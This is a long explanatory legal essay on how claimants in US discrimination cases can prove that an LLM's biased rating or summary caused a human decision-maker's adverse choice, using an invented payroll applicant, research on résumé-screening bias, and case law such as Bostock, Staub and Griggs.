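# Proving causation in discrimination claims over decisions made with LLM advice

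## How a protected trait can affect a human decision through a language model

Discrimination law forbids employers, landlords, lenders and public bodies to treat people worse because of a protected trait, such as race, sex, age or disability. Within limits, it also forbids neutral-looking practices that disadvantage one group more than others. Many of these organisations now use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce a summary, score, ranking or recommendation from an application. A person then looks at this model output and decides. Kyra Wilson, who led an experiment on such decisions at the University of Washington, cites a survey in which most organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review.

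When a language model gives a biased rating to a human decision-maker, responsibility is hard to assign. The organisation can point out that a person made the decision, and the rejected applicant can answer that the person was looking at a biased rating at the time. Both may be right, but neither point establishes whether the rating caused the rejection. That requires evidence about both the model and the person, which usually comes from different sources.

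### One rejection

In an invented but ordinary case, Nadia Rahman applies to run a logistics firm's payroll department. Her CV shows nine years in payroll, a two-year break after the birth of a child, and volunteer work as treasurer of a Bangladeshi women's association. The firm's recruiting software passes the CV to an LLM, which writes a short summary and rates her 61 out of 100. Paul, the recruiter, sees both above the CV when he opens her application. The summary describes her experience accurately and ends by calling her a "capable administrator who may need support in a leadership role". Paul skims the CV, rejects her, and gives the reason as "not enough management experience". Most of the people he interviews have ratings above 70.

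Nadia's sex or ethnicity could have affected Paul's decision through the LLM. It might have given her a lower rating, or written that lukewarm last phrase, because of her name or the women's association, and Paul might have acted on its output. But Paul also saw the name and the association himself, so he could have marked her down because of them without the LLM's influence and used the summary only as cover. Or perhaps Nadia really had managed fewer people than the applicants he interviewed, partly because of her career break. In that case her sex did affect the outcome, but through her management experience, which the firm may be entitled to consider.

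It is also possible that none of this happened and the field was simply strong that week.

Much of the difficulty is that the routes overlap. The model may lower a rating because of a real gap in experience, so a difference in qualifications can also reach Paul through the model. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built a large set of artificial résumés to measure how much of a trait's effect on an LLM's score ran through education and work experience, and how much through name and address. They separated these channels because a gap between groups shows that a disparity exists but not where it comes from. They call the name-and-address channel "redlining", a word that originally described lenders refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Sorting the channels takes judgement, and they accept that other ways of dividing them are plausible. For example, the firm could call Nadia's career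 break missing experience, while she could call it a marker of motherhood.

### The two links

The route through the model has two links. The *first link* is the effect of a protected trait, or a proxy for it, on the model's output. The *second link* is the effect of that output on the decision made by the decider, here Paul.

A claim that the model caused the result must show both that the protected trait changed the model's output and that the output changed the human's decision. Suppose Nadia's rating would have been 61 under any name and with any volunteer work. Paul may have followed it blindly, but her ethnicity did not affect his decision through the model. Now suppose the rating would have been 74 had she applied as Claire Hughes, but Paul had made up his mind from the CV before he saw the rating. The output was skewed, but it did not affect his decision. The trait's effect on the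 rating must also be enough to change the decision in that particular application. A fall from 74 to 61 takes her below the level at which Paul tends to interview people, whereas a fall from 61 to 58 probably changes nothing.

Each link raises a *counterfactual* question, about what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Would the output have differed if the file had shown no sign of her ethnicity? Would Paul have decided differently if the output had been favourable? Someone with access to the software can test the first question with a *counterfactual audit*, which involves changing the name, leaving the rest of the CV alone, running it again and comparing the outputs. The question about Paul is harder to test because he has already seen the original rating and can't judge the file afresh with a better one. The legal claim determines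 how firm the answers must be, and whether the trait has to be decisive or only one factor among several.

A protected trait may not change the model's advice, and the advice may not change the human's decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) varied the names on otherwise identical résumés to signal race and ethnicity, and in some cases Indian caste, and found little or no bias in any of the four LLMs it tested. Other researchers do find effects, so the result depends on the model and the set-up. Participants in the University of Washington experiment chose evenly between white and non-white candidates without advice and largely followed biased advice when they got it, but they were online volunteers choosing among fictitious applicants.

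In some firms the second link may be close to automatic. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, gathered evidence from over 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* (2026). It concluded that many of those automating recruitment probably rely on decisions with no meaningful human involvement, though some of them think of their tools as decision support. If Paul clicks "reject" on everyone below 70 without opening the CV, the rating explains the rejections much better than his own judgement does.

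### What the model does with the file

*Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter of the scientific evidence manual for US federal judges, explains how an LLM predicts text. Training on vast quantities of text gives the program a numerical representation of parts of words and how they go together, which it uses to predict what should come next. In a hiring tool, the surrounding software gives the LLM the job requirements, the firm's screening rules, an instruction such as "rate this candidate from 0 to 100", and the text of the CV. The LLM then produces the rating and summary by predicting the text that should follow.

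A language model can assess a candidate without a separate step that awards points for years of management, though some firms may add one. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had models grade CVs on seven criteria, then combined the grades with a fixed formula. The grades and the formula can be inspected, but the models still produced each grade.

This kind of prediction responds to wording as well as facts. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that rewriting résumés without changing the qualifications reversed a large share of LLM screening decisions. If someone asks the LLM why Nadia got 61, the answer is also predicted text, and Roy and colleagues found that the reasons an LLM gave often diverged from its decision. A stated reason is evidence of what Paul read but only weak evidence of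 what affected the rating.

The form of the output also matters to both links:

- A *score* puts applicants on one scale. Paul can sort by it, and an investigator can later compare two versions of a file to the point. It carries no explanation.
- A *recommendation* proposes an action, such as "interview" or "reject". Counting how often Paul went along with it is easy. Interpreting the count is not, since he may have agreed for his own reasons.
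- A *summary* need not propose anything. It settles which parts of the file Paul meets first, and in what words.

Many tools produce more than one of these for the same applicant. Summaries deserve particular suspicion because they look like neutral clerical work. In a research review, *Mapping the use of large language models in hiring decisions*, Tripathi, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) point out that LLMs can influence how recruiters describe and compare candidates even when people make the final decision.

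In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of an LLM's résumé summary change with the applicant's name. They had four LLMs write summaries with three factual sentences and a closing sentence on how well the applicant fitted the job, and varied only the name to signal different races and sexes. The factual sentences stayed largely stable. The closing sentence usually did too, but in a minority of cases it shifted noticeably, mostly with the open-source models. One applicant for a chief executive's post had "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under a Black man's name. The second description reads as a record of having done the job. When other LLMs scored candidates from the closing sentence alone, no group came out consistently ahead, but the scores varied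 more from name to name. An individual can therefore lose an interview because of her name even though her group is not disadvantaged overall. The experiment did not test whether human recruiters would react as the LLM judges did.

### How a trait survives the removal of names

Deleting the name from a file does not fully hide a person's protected traits, because the file contains many *proxies*, meaning information that reveals a protected trait or correlates with one. Baker and Hobart give the examples of a zip code for demographic background, a surname for religion in some cultures, and the presence or absence of social media accounts for age. A model can learn these connections in training without anyone programming them in.

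*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on résumés without names in a Singapore setting. The résumés had identical qualifications but differed in added lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, such as mosque volunteering, classical Indian dance or building custom PCs. The LLMs identified the intended ethnicity and sex with high accuracy. They could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and sex from hobbies and activities. They also tended to favour résumés with the markers of Chinese and Caucasian men.

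In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave every résumé the same declared language and varied only the prose about community involvement and interests, with an Australian job market in mind. The models could still often work out the applicant's background, yet Chen and Xiao detected no effect on shortlisting, and the differences in scores were tiny. Their shortlisting test had little room to show an effect, since most of the models advanced everybody. They also used different models and markers from Tan and colleagues, so the two results do not flatly contradict each other. Showing that an LLM *could* tell that Nadia was of Bangladeshi origin, from the women's association or anything else, does not show that this lowered her rating, and the first link concerns that effect on the output.

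### The same file, run twice

Ratings can also vary for reasons unrelated to anyone's traits. If Paul's firm ran Nadia's unaltered CV through the model again, the rating might be 66 or 58.

This variation is partly deliberate. At each step, an LLM gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program usually picks among them with some randomness. Even when engineers set the program to always take the most likely piece, the output can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces this to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and the size of the batch affects the order. When two words are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the program picks. Nadia's rating may therefore depend slightly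 on how busy the server was.

A model's scores can vary enough between runs to change who is shortlisted. Ul Haq and colleagues scored the same CVs seven times and drew up a shortlist of five for each job. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, one or two of the usual five would typically drop out on any given run, partly because its scores produced many ties. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the number was closer to one. Adding a name or a demographic label to a CV changed these shortlists about as much as running the model again. Two specialised scoring models in the same test barely varied. An earlier audit, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), compared three runs of each of several chatbots and found that most were fairly consistent in their résumé ratings and a few were unstable. Variation therefore needs to be measured for each tool.

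A single before-and-after comparison therefore proves little. Suppose Nadia's lawyer gets access to the software, changes the name to Claire Hughes, runs it once and gets 66. That result would be weak evidence if a second run of the original file also gave 66. Nadia needs a *noise baseline*, the spread of outputs from the identical file over repeated runs. If her own file gives ratings from 58 to 66 and the Hughes version gives 59 to 67, the test shows no visible effect of the name. If the Hughes version gives 70 to 77, the first link looks real. Noise can also hide a modest but genuine effect.

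Paul saw only one output, so the second link starts from the 61 on his screen, whatever the average of a hundred reruns. Rerunning the model may never reproduce the exact summary he read.

### Who has to prove it

Three sorts of people ask whether the model caused a discriminatory result, and they stand in very different positions.

Nadia, the claimant, starts out knowing only that the firm rejected her and perhaps that it uses "AI tools". She has not seen the rating or the summary, and she does not know what Paul did with them. The ICO reported in its *Key findings* from its work on recruitment that employers often gave candidates only general information about their tools, or just a reference to another company's privacy policy. Many did not explain the logic involved because they did not believe that automated decisions were taking place.

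A court has to decide after the event whether a protected trait affected the decision. It can make the firm hand over records, and in a civil case it decides on the balance of probabilities, which requires that an effect be more likely than not but doesn't require scientific certainty. But the court needs evidence about this firm's tool and this decision. Baker and Hobart advise judges to ask whether a method has proved effective in the context for which a party offers it. Roy and colleagues treat a résumé screener as a combination of model, instructions, rules and output format. An experiment on the LLM alone therefore settles little about a product that uses the same LLM with a different prompt.

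An auditor, who may be a regulator, an academic or a consultant working for the firm, can run Nadia's CV through the tool a hundred times under ten names, if given access. This experiment can establish the first link far better than Nadia could from a single rejection letter. Few employers seem to ask for such tests. The ICO found that only a handful of those it spoke to regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias. Auditors usually have more trouble with the second link, because the evidence of what recruiters do with the output is in the firm's own records. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the University of Washington experiment, said her team had to simulate the whole exercise because "getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible".

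## Choosing a US claim and its test of causation

A claimant who obtains hiring data must still fit it to a law, and US laws differ in how strict their tests of causation are. If Nadia's firm were American, she could sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. She could add a claim of ethnic discrimination under section 1981, an 1866 law on equal rights to make contracts, which courts apply to jobs. She would need the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) for a claim of age discrimination.

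She also has to choose between two theories, *disparate treatment*, which is worse treatment because of a protected trait, and *disparate impact*, which is unjustified harm to one group from a neutral practice. Title VII allows both theories, but section 1981 allows only disparate treatment. Lawyers often plead claims under both laws because Title VII caps compensatory and punitive damages at $300,000 even against the largest employers, and section 1981 has no cap.

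### One cause among several

In most disparate-treatment claims, the protected trait must be a *but-for cause*, a factor without which the result would not have happened. The Supreme Court applied this rule to age in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009). Jack Gross, an insurance manager in his fifties, said his employer had moved him to a lesser job because of his age. He argued that the company should have to prove it would have moved him anyway, but the Court left the whole burden of proof with him.

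The majority also wrote that age had to be "the" but-for cause, which sounds like the only cause. In *The Coming Causation Revolution in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, Shu (2022) blames that word for much of a decade of confusion in which courts dismissed too many claims before trial for lack of causation.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about employers who fired people for being gay or transgender, the U.S. Supreme Court largely clarified the but-for test of causation. Justice Gorsuch explained that a court applying the test should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A result can have several but-for causes. If two cars collide because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, each failure is a but-for cause of the crash. So an employer can't avoid liability just by naming another factor that contributed. *Bostock* interpreted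 only Title VII, and *Potential Application of Bostock v. Clayton County to Other Civil Rights Statutes* (Back and Cole, 2021) considers how far it carries over to other laws. The point about several causes should carry over easily, since the Court took it from the ordinary law of causation.

If Nadia argues that her ethnicity affected the decision through the model, this test would require her to show both that it lowered her rating and that a higher rating would have got her an interview. Her career break may also be a but-for cause without defeating her claim, but proof that Paul would have rejected her even with a rating of 74 would defeat it.

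The test concerns individuals rather than group averages. In *Bostock*, the Court imagined an employer who fires a woman for being too masculine and a man for being too feminine, and concluded that firing both doubles the employer's liability instead of cancelling it. An applicant could therefore have a claim even if the model's scores vary from name to name with no group consistently ahead, as they did in the models Nghiem and colleagues tested.

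A Black-owned television company sued Comcast under section 1981 for refusing to carry its channels, and the appeal court let the case go ahead because race might have played some role. In 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. The National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock* explains that a section 1981 claimant has to show but-for cause, and that this burden stays the same throughout the lawsuit. Before she could use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, Nadia would therefore have to allege facts that make it plausible that her race changed the result. She would have to do this without having seen her rating.

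### Whose motive?

Disparate treatment requires a discriminatory motive as well as causation, and motive is hard to show when the bias comes from software. Paul may not know that the rating changed with her name, and an LLM has no motive in the legal sense. The cat's paw rule can make an employer liable when an unbiased decision-maker acts on a biased subordinate's report, but a claimant would have to argue separately that the rule applies when a program takes the subordinate's place.

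Nadia could also argue that *Bostock*'s test is enough by itself. If the firm's process treats a Bangladeshi name worse than an English one, the firm has treated her worse because of her ethnicity, whatever anyone had in mind. The firm would answer that the employers in *Bostock* knew exactly why they were firing people, so the Court had to decide only whether a known reason counted as sex, not what happens when nobody at the firm knows the reason. The firm's reading of the case seems stronger to me, but it is a weaker defense for a firm that has seen an audit showing the skew and keeps using the tool.

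Sometimes a claimant can leave the model out of her case. Without direct evidence of bias, courts usually follow a method from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The claimant shows that she was qualified and lost out in circumstances that suggest discrimination, the employer gives its reason, and she tries to prove that the reason is false. Paul's reason was "not enough management experience". If he interviewed several men who had managed fewer people than Nadia, a jury could infer discrimination without any evidence about the ratings. If the firm replied that Paul was only following the score, it would concede the second link, that the score influenced his decision.

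### When the trait only played a part

Congress gave Title VII claimants an easier test of causation in 1991. An employer breaks the law under this test if a protected trait was a *motivating factor* in the decision, even if other factors also motivated it. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Desert Palace v. Costa* (2003) that claimants can meet the test with circumstantial evidence.

The motivating-factor test mostly relaxes the second link, between the rating and Paul's decision. Nadia must still show that her sex or ethnicity lowered the rating, but then she only has to show that Paul gave the rating some weight. A fall from 61 to 58 might count under this test, though it would probably not help her under the but-for rule. The problem about motive remains, because "motivating" still refers to a person's reasons.

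The limit is on remedies. If the firm proves that it would have made the same decision had the trait played no part, the court can still declare that it broke the law, order it to change its practices and make it pay Nadia's lawyers, but can't award her damages or the job. That may suit a campaign group that wants a biased tool switched off, but it's a poor result for Nadia. The burden of proof is on the firm, though, which helps her a good deal when nobody can rerun Paul's decision without the rating.

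This route covers only the traits that Title VII lists. *Gross* closed it for age, and *Comcast* closed it for section 1981.

### Models that favour minority or female applicants

Some models favour women or minority candidates, so the claimant may be a man or a white applicant.

Until 2025, five federal appeal circuits required extra evidence from majority-group claimants. Marlean Ames, a straight woman, said that Ohio's youth services department had passed her over and then demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. The Sixth Circuit required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting that the employer discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in June 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*). Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Ends Heightened Evidentiary Hurdle for "Majority Group" Plaintiffs* (2025) predicted that more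 of these claims in the five circuits would survive summary judgment, where a judge can end a case without a trial. A white man whose rating rises when his CV carries a Black man's name now faces the same tests as Nadia.

Equal standards also restrict how a firm can repair a biased tool. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose a disparate-impact suit. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex. If a firm discovers that its model gives lower scores to applicants with Bangladeshi names, it can hide names from the model or replace the model for everybody. If it instead added ten points to each Bangladeshi applicant's score, other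 applicants could sue.

### A practice that harms a group

Disparate impact liability began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and they disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Court held that an employer can be liable for such a practice even if it did not intend to discriminate.

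A modern Title VII disparate-impact case has three steps. First, the claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would serve its needs with less harm. The National Women's Law Center (2026) and the Justice Department describe these steps in much the same way, though they disagree about almost everything else here.

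The first link is looser in these cases. Suppose the model lowers ratings for career breaks, and women have more of them. Nadia's rating might be the same under a man's name, so a counterfactual audit that swaps names would find no difference. But the practice still falls more heavily on women, which is enough for the first step. The effect that Yu and colleagues traced through work experience counts here, as does the one through name and address. The second link is still necessary, because ratings don't cause a gap in interviews if recruiters ignore them.

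The claimant also has to identify the practice that caused the harm. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), most of the better jobs at an Alaskan salmon cannery went to white workers, and most of the cannery jobs went to non-white workers. The Court held that this imbalance was not enough unless the claimants identified the practice that caused it. Congress reversed other parts of the decision in 1991 but kept this requirement.

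In Nadia's case, the firm could say that the LLM rejected nobody and that each recruiter made his own decision. *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) partly answers this. Clara Watson, a Black employee, lost four promotions to white colleagues at a bank that had no formal criteria and relied on its supervisors' judgement. The Court allowed disparate-impact claims against such subjective decisions, so an employer can't avoid a claim just by having a person make the final decision. But Watson still had to show that the practice caused the exclusion, and the judgements of thirty recruiters may not amount to one practice with one effect.

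Congress made an exception for decision-making processes whose elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". If a claimant shows this, the court can treat the whole process as one practice. The memorandum that Congress adopted as the official explanation gives the example of the minimum height and weight that Alabama once set for prison guards, which both served to measure strength. A summary that Paul reads alongside the CV looks harder to separate from his judgement than a score he sorts by. But the claimant has to prove that the elements can't be separated, and if the firm logged every rating and decision, an expert can probably compare the stages. It makes sense for a claimant to plead the rating, the recruiters' use of it and the combined process in the alternative.

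Firms may also defend a test by pointing to a fair overall result. Connecticut did this with a written test for promotion to supervisor, which about 54% of Black candidates passed, against about 80% of white candidates. The Black pass rate was roughly two-thirds of the white rate, well below the 80% threshold in the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb for identifying possible discrimination. The state then promoted about 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that the "bottom line" favoured Black candidates. The Court rejected this defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), because the success of other Black candidates did not restore the chance of promotion to those who had failed the test.

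*Teal* is clearly relevant to a firm that rejects everyone rated below 70 and then corrects the balance among those who remain. It is less clear how far it applies to a rating that recruiters are free to ignore, since nobody who failed the Connecticut test could proceed. Evidence that recruiters hardly ever open a CV rated below 70 would make the two situations much more alike, because the second link would then function like the state's pass mark.

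### Robust causality in housing

*Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers landlords and mortgage lenders. A Dallas charity alleged that the state gave too many tax credits to low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few to white suburbs. The Court required "robust causality", meaning that a statistical gap isn't enough unless the claimant points to a policy that causes it. The charity then lost in the trial court because it had challenged officials' use of discretion without isolating a specific policy. Appeals courts have since disagreed about how strict the causality requirement is.

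Causation is hard for a tenant to prove when the model reproduces a difference already in the data. Suppose an LLM recommends against applicants with old eviction filings, and Black applicants in that city have more of them. The landlord will say that it did not create this difference. The tenant will answer that the difference kept nobody out of an apartment until the landlord used the recommendations to turn people away. I think the tenant is right about causation, at least where the landlord routinely follows the recommendations, and that the landlord would do better to argue that its practice is justified. But a court that reads "robust" strictly may end the case before considering justification.

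Justification depends on whether the practice serves a real need of the job or the business, and whether something less discriminatory would work as well. An LLM rating is open to challenge on the first question if nobody has compared it with later job performance. On the second, an auditor could run the same model with hobbies and career gaps hidden. If it picks equally good candidates with a smaller difference between groups, that is strong evidence of a less discriminatory alternative.

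Disparate-impact claims over age follow their own rules. The Supreme Court allowed them under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) in 2005, but an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that only existing employees can bring these claims. This limit matters because *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known US case on AI screening, includes one from job applicants.

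### The federal retreat

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, used to be a possible ally for applicants. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejects much of disparate-impact liability and tells agencies to stop giving it priority. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory. The CHRO Association's *EEOC Moves to Repeal Longstanding Safe Harbor for Voluntary Affirmative Action Plans* reports that the EEOC also closed its disparate-impact investigations.

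The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, gave the legal argument for the retreat on 9 June 2026 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional because fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. The office instead reads disparate impact as only a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. Under that reading, an employer need only show that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid purpose, while claimants must allege specific causation from the start of the case and prove an alternative that works equally well. The office considers aptitude tests and background checks presumptively job-related. It does not list LLM ratings, but an employer would surely compare them to aptitude tests.

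Private claimants can still sue. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* points out that the DOJ opinion changes neither Title VII nor the precedents, and Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that it binds only the EEOC. The opinion doesn't address age. But it relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and the Court may treat Title VII similarly.

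Claimants have for now lost the EEOC as an investigator. Anyone suing under Title VII must first file a charge with the agency, which can demand records from the employer at no cost to the applicant. If the agency closes the file, she can still sue on her own. The loss matters more to someone rejected with the help of software she has never seen than to someone whose manager insulted her in front of colleagues.

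The EEOC is also removing the guidance around these claims. It is rescinding its part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported a projected final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and said other agencies' use of the guidelines would not be affected. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end its workforce reporting requirements. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reported that in October the agency voted to withdraw its advice on screening applicants with criminal histories.

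People who depend on federally funded services have weaker protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers bodies that receive federal money, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) private individuals have been unable to sue under its disparate-impact regulations, which only the agencies could enforce. The Justice Department withdrew its regulations in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the health department. If a state caseworker turns down a Medicaid applicant after reading a skewed summary,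 Title VI now offers the applicant little help unless the discrimination was intentional.

In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to declare that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. Its final rule eliminated or narrowed three protections, and two civil rights and community groups sued over it on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second challenge. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases.

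State law has become more important as a result, and whether a public agency will help a claimant prove her case may now depend on where she lives. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) confirms that the June opinion leaves state claims in place. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect. California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. In disparate-treatment cases, California courts ask whether the trait was a "substantial" motivating factor, a test between the two federal ones in strictness. New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover housing and lending as well as jobs.

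### The claims compared

| Claim | Cause the claimant must show | What defeats or limits it | Links needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment under section 1981 or the ADEA | The trait was a but-for cause | The result would have been the same without the trait | Both, and the change in output must be large enough to change the decision |
| Title VII, motivating factor | The trait played a part | Proof of the "same decision" removes damages and the job, but not liability | Both, but the output need only have carried some weight |
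| Disparate treatment by showing a false reason | The stated reason is untrue and discrimination explains the result | An honest reason, even a mistaken one | Neither |
| Title VII disparate impact | A particular practice, or an inseparable process, causes a gap between groups | Business necessity, unless a less discriminatory alternative exists | The first for the group, whatever the reason for the gap; the second, unless the output itself screens people out |
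| ADEA disparate impact | As under Title VII | A reasonable factor other than age; in some circuits, being an applicant | As under Title VII |
| Fair Housing Act disparate impact | A specific policy causes the gap, with "robust causality" | A gap the defendant did not create; a valid interest with no less discriminatory alternative | As under Title VII |

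## When a person reviews a biased recommendation before deciding

Nadia's firm will say that Paul read her CV and was free to interview her whatever her rating was. Whether this defence works depends on how much the law requires the rating to have influenced his decision. US courts faced this kind of question long before recruiters used language models, in cases where an unprejudiced manager fired someone because of a prejudiced supervisor's report. They developed the *cat's paw rule*, named after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire for it.

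The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist whose training took him away one weekend a month and two to three weeks a year. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented this and asked a colleague to help her "get rid of him". In January 2004 she gave him a written warning for breaking a rule that, according to Staub, did not exist. The warning ordered him to report to her or to her boss, Michael Korenchuk, whenever he had no patients. In April Korenchuk told Linda Buck, the head of human resources, that Staub had left his desk without telling a supervisor. Staub said he had left Korenchuk a voicemail. Buck looked through Staub's personnel file and fired him. Staub complained that Mulally had made up the grounds for the warning, but Buck did not raise this with her.

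Nobody claimed that Buck was biased against reservists, but a jury still found for Staub and awarded him $57,640. The Seventh Circuit threw out the verdict because its rule required the biased supervisor to have had "singular influence" over the decision-maker, and Buck had looked beyond what the two supervisors told her.

The Supreme Court rejected that rule. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of discriminatory hostility, intending to cause a dismissal or similar harm, and the act is a *proximate cause* of that harm. Proximate cause requires a fairly direct connection and excludes remote or accidental links. It does not require a minimum share of the influence. An injury can have several proximate causes, so Buck's own judgement and Korenchuk's report could both qualify.

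Staub sued under a law that protects service members, but its motivating-factor wording is very close to Title VII's. Courts have had to adapt the cat's paw rule for claims that require a but-for cause. In *Zamora v. City of Houston* (2015), the Fifth Circuit held that a police officer alleging retaliation could still use the rule under the but-for test. In *Sims v. MVM* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit held that proximate cause is not enough in an age case, where the supervisor's bias must have made the difference to the outcome.

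### Does an independent review break the chain?

Proctor Hospital argued that an employer should not be liable if the decision-maker investigates independently. The Court declined to adopt that rule. An employer is not liable if the investigation leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act, but under the service members' law the employer has to prove this. The biased report can remain a cause if the investigator takes it into account without establishing that the dismissal was "entirely justified" apart from it. An investigator who relies on facts from the biased supervisor has in effect delegated part of the investigation to that supervisor.

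Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the result but wanted more protection for careful employers. He compared the decider to a judge who believes a witness without delegating any of the decision to that witness. Under his approach, an employer would not be liable if its decider learned that a report might be tainted, investigated reasonably and found too little evidence to dispute it. But he too would have held an employer liable if its decider rubber-stamped a biased recommendation.

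Since then, appeals courts have paid close attention to where the reviewer got the facts. In *Woods v. City of Berwyn* (2015), a fire chief brought disciplinary charges against a lieutenant, who said they were motivated by discrimination. A board held a hearing, took evidence from both sides and reached its own conclusion about what the lieutenant had done. The Seventh Circuit found that this broke the causal chain between the chief's alleged bias and the board's decision. In *Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service* (2016), by contrast, a paramedics' company fired a woman who had complained of sexual harassment, relying on messages that the accused colleague had allegedly doctored. The company had declined her offer to show her own phone. The Second Circuit let her suit proceed because an employer can be liable when its own negligence gives effect to a colleague's retaliation.

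Paul's check of Nadia's rating against the model's summary therefore counts for little, since both come from the model suspected of bias. Reading her CV counts for more, but he opened it with the 61 already on his screen and may have read it with that number in mind. Later sections cover the experiments on how well people resist such advice. The firm would have a much stronger case if Paul had written down his own assessment before the rating appeared. It could also show that he turned down every applicant with less than five years of management experience, whatever their rating. That reason for rejecting her would stand without the model, unless the five-year rule is itself open to a disparate-impact claim.

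### When the biased subordinate is a program

Bias in the rating could affect Paul's decision much as the hostility behind Korenchuk's report affected Buck's. Both looked like routine paperwork, and the person acting on each had no obvious reason to distrust it. The Court also worried that an employer could avoid liability by isolating a personnel official from the supervisors and asking that official to read the file before firing anyone. A firm that has software rate its applicants and a recruiter act on the ratings has set up a similar arrangement, even if it only meant to save time.

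The analogy fails because *Staub* requires someone who acts from hostility and wants the harm to happen, and an LLM does neither. The Court also considered an unbiased decider who relies on a report without knowing that it came about through discrimination. It thought it would be "a considerable stretch" to call discrimination a "motivating factor" in her decision. Nadia could be in roughly this position even if she proved that her name lowered the rating and that the rating led Paul to reject her. The cat's paw rule would help her connect the rating to the rejection, but she would still need to trace the rating to a person with a discriminatory motive.

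The easiest such person to find is whoever wrote the prompt. Suppose the firm's finance director adds a line telling the model to mark down long career breaks, because he thinks mothers leave. He has a discriminatory motive and wants those applicants rejected, and the model follows his instruction. *Staub* then applies almost unchanged, with the LLM as one more step between the biased manager and Paul. The same is true if an LLM summarises an employee's performance reviews for a promotion panel and one reviewer wrote his out of spite, though the claimant would have to show that the summary included that reviewer's criticism.

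A claim is harder to prove when the bias comes from people outside the firm. Cunningham-Parmeter's *Discrimination by Algorithm* (2023) considers companies that use algorithms to turn customers' ratings of workers into employment decisions, although some customers may rate workers lower for racist or sexist reasons. The Court held Proctor Hospital responsible for its supervisors because they were its agents, but customers are not a company's agents. The millions of people whose writing went into an LLM's training data had no view about Nadia and have even less connection to the employer than customers do.

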